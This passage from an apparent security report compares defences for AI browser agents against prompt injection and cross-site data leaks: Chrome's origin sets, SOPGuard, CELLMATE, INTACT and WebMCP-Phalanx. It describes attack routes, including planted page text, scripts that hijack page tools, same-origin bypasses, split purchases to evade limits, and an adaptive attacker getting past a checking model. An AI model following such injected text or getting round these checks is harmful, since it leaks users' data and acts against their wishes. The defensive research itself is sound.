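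Chrome's first release was simpler than this design and tracked only the read-writable set. Parker doesn't explain how it treated sites that the agent only needed to read. Chrome might have made them writable too, or let the agent read them without the origin check. Either way, the release lacked the separation that would keep the recipe site from receiving data.

Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026) and promoted it again at its developer conference in May (Google, 2026). In describing auto browse, Google Cloud repeats that the critic checks each action and that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins. Google does not appear to have announced that the separate read-only set is in use.

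Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Keeping page text away from the gating function partly answers this objection, but the planner proposes the origins, and a hostile page can influence the planner. A relevant site can also be hostile. If the user asks for the best price on a kettle, an attacker's shop is relevant by any reasonable test.

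Parker gives no success rates for attacks on the design. Google tests it with automated attackers and pays up to $20,000 for serious breaches. Zenity's August 2026 attack on Gemini reached programs outside the browser, so it provides little evidence of how well the origin sets work.

### Labels that follow the text

Both rules control which sites an assistant may use. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, instead tracks where each piece of text came from and checks that origin when the assistant tries to write the text somewhere.

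Suppose a user asks the assistant to look up an order on a shop's website and tell a friend on Discord when it will arrive.

1. Label: The assistant reads the order page. SOPGuard stores the page's text in a database and labels it with the shop's origin.
2. Propagate: The assistant composes the sentence "The parcel arrives on Tuesday". The order page doesn't contain this exact sentence, so SOPGuard asks the model which stored texts it drew on. The model names the order page, and the sentence inherits the shop's label.
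3. Compare: The assistant tries to type the sentence into Discord. SOPGuard compares the sentence's label with Discord's origin, finds that they differ, and holds the action.
4. Ask: A pop-up warns the user that the assistant wants to write data from the shop's origin into Discord's. The assistant types the sentence only if the user clicks "Approve".

A sentence may draw on several sites. If a text x derives from a set J of stored texts, its labels are O(x) = ⋃ Oⱼ for all j in J, where Oⱼ is the set of origins labeled on text j. SOPGuard interrupts the assistant if O(x) contains any origin other than that of the receiving page. If the user approves the transfer, it is equivalent to copying and pasting by hand.

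Without the second step, SOPGuard would have to treat each sentence as drawing on everything in the chat, as Trail of Bits' rule does. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches by comparing predicted labels with labels that people had assigned. They divided the number of labels in both sets by the number in either, so a sentence that draws on the shop and a calendar but carries only the shop's label scores ½. The blanket rule scored poorly throughout, whereas SOPGuard with GPT-5.4 or o3 averaged at least 0.955 when the assistant had read between two and ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

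Unprotected assistants often leaked data on SOPBench. SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, both with planted text and in the framed-page test without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. With o3 on Mind2Web, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, the average time rose from about 204 seconds to 209.

SOPGuard also did little or no harm to the assistant's usefulness. Wang and colleagues ran three general benchmarks and 100 harmless tasks across different origins, five times with each of three models. No score fell by as much as one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs would have shown a large effect but are too few to rule out a small one.

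None of the five detectors tested as a replacement for SOPGuard could reliably identify hostile pages. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages. A detector also can't prevent leaks that happen without an attacker.

The zero depends on how users respond to the pop-up, because SOPGuard prevents a leak by waiting for the user. Wang and colleagues report no test of those responses. The pop-up names only the two origins, so if planted text on Discord leads the assistant to add the user's home address to the message, the user sees the same warning as for the harmless version and has good reason to approve it.

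SOPGuard also relies on a model in the second step. If the model wrongly attributes a sentence to the receiving page alone, no warning appears. The researchers tried to cause this error with planted text in 100 test cases. Handwritten text had almost no effect, and automatically improved text raised the violation rate slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The extra model calls cost money.

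An attacker can avoid the comparison when the source and receiving pages share an origin, as Google Docs and Google Forms do. SOPGuard would then let an assistant copy text from a user's private document into an attacker's form without a warning. The checks Wang and colleagues describe also apply to tools that type text into pages, but the researchers do not mention the tool that opens web addresses, which would need a check like Chrome's.

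### Rules that websites write

An origin rule cannot express a limit such as "the agent may comment on this project but not delete it", because both actions take place on the same site. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) lets the website define such limits.

These limits are hard to write in terms of clicks, because a click at the same position might open an email on one page and delete one on another. In an early experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but it got there through a search engine. They therefore check the requests the browser sends to the website's server. Placing an order on Amazon, for example, produces a particular kind of request no matter what the agent clicked.

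The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each security-relevant request a name such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". They or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, deny it or set a condition. One policy for Amazon permits an order only if the total is below a limit. An agent could get around this by placing two orders that are each below the limit, such as two of $49, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one.

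When the user gives the agent a task, a model predicts which websites it involves and picks the fewest policies that allow the task. This model receives only the user's request and the list of policies, so hostile pages cannot influence its choice. The user reviews the selection and can change it, for example by lowering the spending limit. The policies then stay fixed, and a browser extension blocks every request they don't allow, including requests to unrelated sites.

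Meng and colleagues tested the policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose exactly the right policies in over 94% of the tasks in every category. The models were less reliable at filling in details such as price limits and quantities. In the 32 shopping tasks that required this, they got both the policies and the details right in 81% to 97% of cases. Some errors gave the agent more power than it needed, and the user might not notice these errors in the review.

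To test the blocking, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and do other damage on the software platform GitLab, while the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12. It made loading a series of GitLab pages 7.25% slower with 100 sitemap entries and 15% slower with 300, but this delay is small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

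All 12 attacks required a forbidden action, but CELLMATE doesn't check what an agent writes during a permitted one. If the user asks for a comment on an issue, a hijacked agent can put private data in that comment. Assistants leaked data this way on SOPBench's GitHub pages, so CELLMATE would probably not have stopped those leaks. SOPGuard would have caught them but would not prevent an agent from deleting a project, so the two designs complement each other.

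CELLMATE's bigger problem is that it needs websites to cooperate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it places a burden on web developers and works only if their policies are correct. Meng and colleagues compare writing a sitemap to writing documentation for programmers, and they think developers have good reason to protect their users. They built a sitemap for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions. Where a sitemap is missing or incomplete, users have no more protection than they do today. Meng and colleagues also note that most websites took about two decades to adopt encryption, which suggests that agent sitemaps may also spread slowly.

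Users also have to phrase requests precisely. CELLMATE rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a shop.

### Who put each part of the page there

Chrome's frame filter relies on a frame's origin to show who supplied its content, but much third-party content isn't in frames. When a site loads an advertiser's script, the script can write a button directly into the site's page, and the browser treats that button as the site's.

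In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) measured how common this is on the front pages of 1,270 websites. Iqbal recorded which script had created or changed each element (a part of the page, such as a link, button or paragraph). On average, third parties were responsible for 22.7% of a page's elements, but ordinary browser attribution assigned them only 10%. Overall, the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, including about nine in ten third-party text fields, where an assistant might type something private. These misattributed elements would pass Chrome's filter.

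Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses this record to limit what a manipulated model can do. Current assistants usually give the model a whole page at once, so text in one part of the page can cause a click in another. INTACT first picks the part of the page that seems relevant, then gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of earlier steps that contains no page text. The model chooses only whether and how to use that element. Ordinary code then checks that the element permits the action. The model can't click a paragraph outside any link or button, regardless of its text. If a third party created or changed the element, INTACT prompts the user before acting.

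In one example, a shop's checkout page contains a frame from a payment company. The same-origin policy prevents the company from reading the basket, but the company adds an invisible field for the names of the items in it. A conventional assistant filled in this field along with the card details. INTACT couldn't, because the model never received the basket and the field together.

Iqbal then inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 of the pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an assistant that an attacker had fully persuaded. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% led to a proposed action, which the user would still have had to approve.

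With this protection, planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds but has not built that version. The cost per task roughly doubled, to less than half a cent.

Isolation also makes some tasks harder. In 3.7% of tasks, a model acting as judge found the conventional plan suitable but not INTACT's. That figure is probably too low, because the judge was often undecided. Among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, the share was 6.5%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test shows only whether they selected sensible elements. INTACT cannot compare prices in different parts of a page or copy a recipe's ingredients to a supermarket's website, because no text passes from one decision to the next.

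INTACT trusts whatever the website's server delivers, which normally includes other users' comments and reviews. A hostile comment could not direct a click elsewhere on the page, but INTACT might follow a link inside the comment without confirmation. The page's scripts could also tamper with the recording code, which runs alongside them, so Iqbal suggests moving that code into the browser.

### Tools that web pages offer

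WebMCP, a standard being drafted at the W3C, would let web pages offer functions for agents to use. A shop could provide a "checkout" tool, for example, so that the agent wouldn't have to find and click the right buttons. Each tool has a name and a description, which the model reads to decide when to use it.

All the scripts in a page share its origin, so an advertiser's script on a shop's page can register tools alongside the shop's own. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that the script can also remove or replace the shop's tool. The agent would then call the advertiser's version as if it were the shop's, and an origin check cannot detect the substitution.

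WebMCP-Phalanx binds each tool to the script that registered it. The browser gives that script a credential that other scripts cannot forge, and a script must present the credential to change or remove the tool. In the tests, attacks that tried to replace or remove tools succeeded in all 20 attempts without this protection and in none with it.

A script can also register its own tool containing hostile text. WebMCP-Phalanx therefore uses two models. One reads tool descriptions and results but can't use tools, and the other can use tools but normally receives text only after the first has checked it. With this arrangement, successful attacks fell from 69 out of 80 to none through tool descriptions, and from 42 out of 80 to 2 through tool results. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 of 80 with no attack and no defence, a difference that was not statistically significant.

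The credentials alone did almost nothing to stop these attacks. When the system used only its trust labels, 71 and 38 of them succeeded. A hostile advertiser's script that registers a tool gets a valid credential like any other script. The credential shows that a tool still belongs to whoever registered it, but not whether the owner deserves trust. Lee, Chang and colleagues want browsers to record which script registered each tool and websites to declare which scripts they trust, much as websites list approved scripts in a content security policy. Iqbal's record of who wrote each element would meet a similar need.

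The defense also looks less secure against an attacker who knows how the checking model works. Such an attacker got past the check on tool descriptions in 15 of 16 cases, usually after one revision, because a tool's name could lead the agent to use it before the check had finished. The researchers recommend holding back every tool call until the system has checked everything the agent will see about that tool.

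One experiment examined text that stays in an assistant's history after the user leaves a page. A tool on the first page returned false instructions for a bank transfer, and the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the user moved on lowered the rate only to 70%, because the model still had the text. When the system also stopped trusting everything the tool had returned, the rate fell to zero. Other assistants could do the same with text from closed pages.

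Lee, Chang and colleagues ran their prototype as JavaScript in the page, where its protections are weaker than they would be inside the browser. WebMCP is still a draft, so such protections can be added before websites depend on it.

### How the designs compare

The table uses the four losses from the start of the report: secrecy, integrity, authorship and control.

| Design | Who writes the rule | What enforces it | Losses it reduces | Cost to the user |
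|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' rule | The browser maker, once for all tasks | A list of origins in the browser (not yet built) | Secrecy between sites; some loss of control | Most tasks that span sites fail |
| Chrome's full design | A gating function, for each task | The browser, with a second model checking actions | Control; secrecy between sites | Confirmations before sensitive steps |
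| SOPGuard | The browser maker, once for all tasks | The browser, using labels that a model helps to assign | Secrecy between sites | A pop-up when text crosses sites; tasks take 2% to 6% longer |
| CELLMATE | Websites or trusted third parties | A browser extension that blocks requests | Control; secrecy if the leak needs a forbidden request | A review before each task; precise requests |
| INTACT | Web standards, plus a rule about third parties | Code around the model | Control; secrecy within a page | Much slower planning; some confirmations |
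| WebMCP-Phalanx | The browser maker, once for all tools | Browser credentials and a model that checks text | Control; integrity of the page's tools | Extra model calls; confirmations for untrusted tools |

None of the six protects authorship, and they do little to protect the integrity of ordinary answers. When an assistant repeats the fake bank's telephone number in its own panel, it sends no text to another site and takes no forbidden action. SOPGuard comes closest to a remedy because its database records where the number came from. A browser could show that source next to the answer, but SOPGuard leaves the assistant's messages unchanged.

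### Warning fatigue

Most of these designs leave difficult decisions to the user. As Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned, frequent requests make people less careful, so too many harmless ones reduce security as well as convenience.

Iqbal found that with INTACT, 112 of 1,091 tasks without an attack would have required the user's consent. In 58 of these, the assistant was answering a cookie notice or similar dialog from another company. In 22, the site kept its images or other files under a different domain name, and in the remaining 32, the page contained an embedded service such as a video player. A user would see a request in about one in ten of these tasks and would be right to approve every one. When an attack led to a request, the request most often concerned a "Continue" button and would look just as routine.

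SOPGuard checks text each time the assistant types, so a recipe with 12 ingredients might produce 12 pop-ups if the assistant searches for each one separately. The browser could remember the first approval for the rest of the task, but a hostile receiving page could then request other data from the same source without triggering another warning.

Chrome asks the user to confirm only steps with serious consequences. It asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. It also tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message, but it relies partly on models to detect those steps. WebMCP-Phalanx would ask only about tools it classes as untrusted, though its developers have not tested that part.

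With CELLMATE, the user approves a short list of permissions before the agent has read anything hostile, which is a better time for approval. The list is based on the request the user has just made, and a page can't change it later. The user still has to notice any unnecessary permission, and someone who approves such lists several times a day may stop reading them.

Longer warnings may not help. Trail of Bits considered showing users the exact text of each document before the model receives it, which would reveal hidden instructions. It concluded that people would probably accept long documents without reading them, and called the likely result "security theater".
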